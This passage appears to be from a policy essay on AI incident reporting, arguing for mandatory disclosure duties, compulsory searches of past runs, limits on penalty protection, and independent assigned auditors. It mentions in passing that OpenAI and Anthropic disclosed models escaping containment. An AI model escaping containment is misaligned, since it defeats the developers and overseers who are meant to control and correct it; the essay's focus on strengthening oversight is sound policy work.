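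Under the present system, developers that disclose incidents are already at a disadvantage. OpenAI reviewed billions of old runs without being required to, and both the anger in Australia and the lawsuit in California concern incidents that it disclosed itself. When KQED reported on the Hugging Face breach in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Other developers may have had no such incidents, or may not have looked. A duty on every developer would at least reduce the disadvantage of being candid.

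Legislators can reduce the incentive further by making the search compulsory, as OpenAI has proposed for models in training and evaluation. Australia expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. That protection should not cover the original failure if the company was reckless, or companies could rely on prompt reporting instead of taking care.

Independent auditors could check whether a developer is looking hard enough for warning signs, but Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues. Newsom's advisers suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to developers, so that a company could not choose the auditor least likely to find problems.
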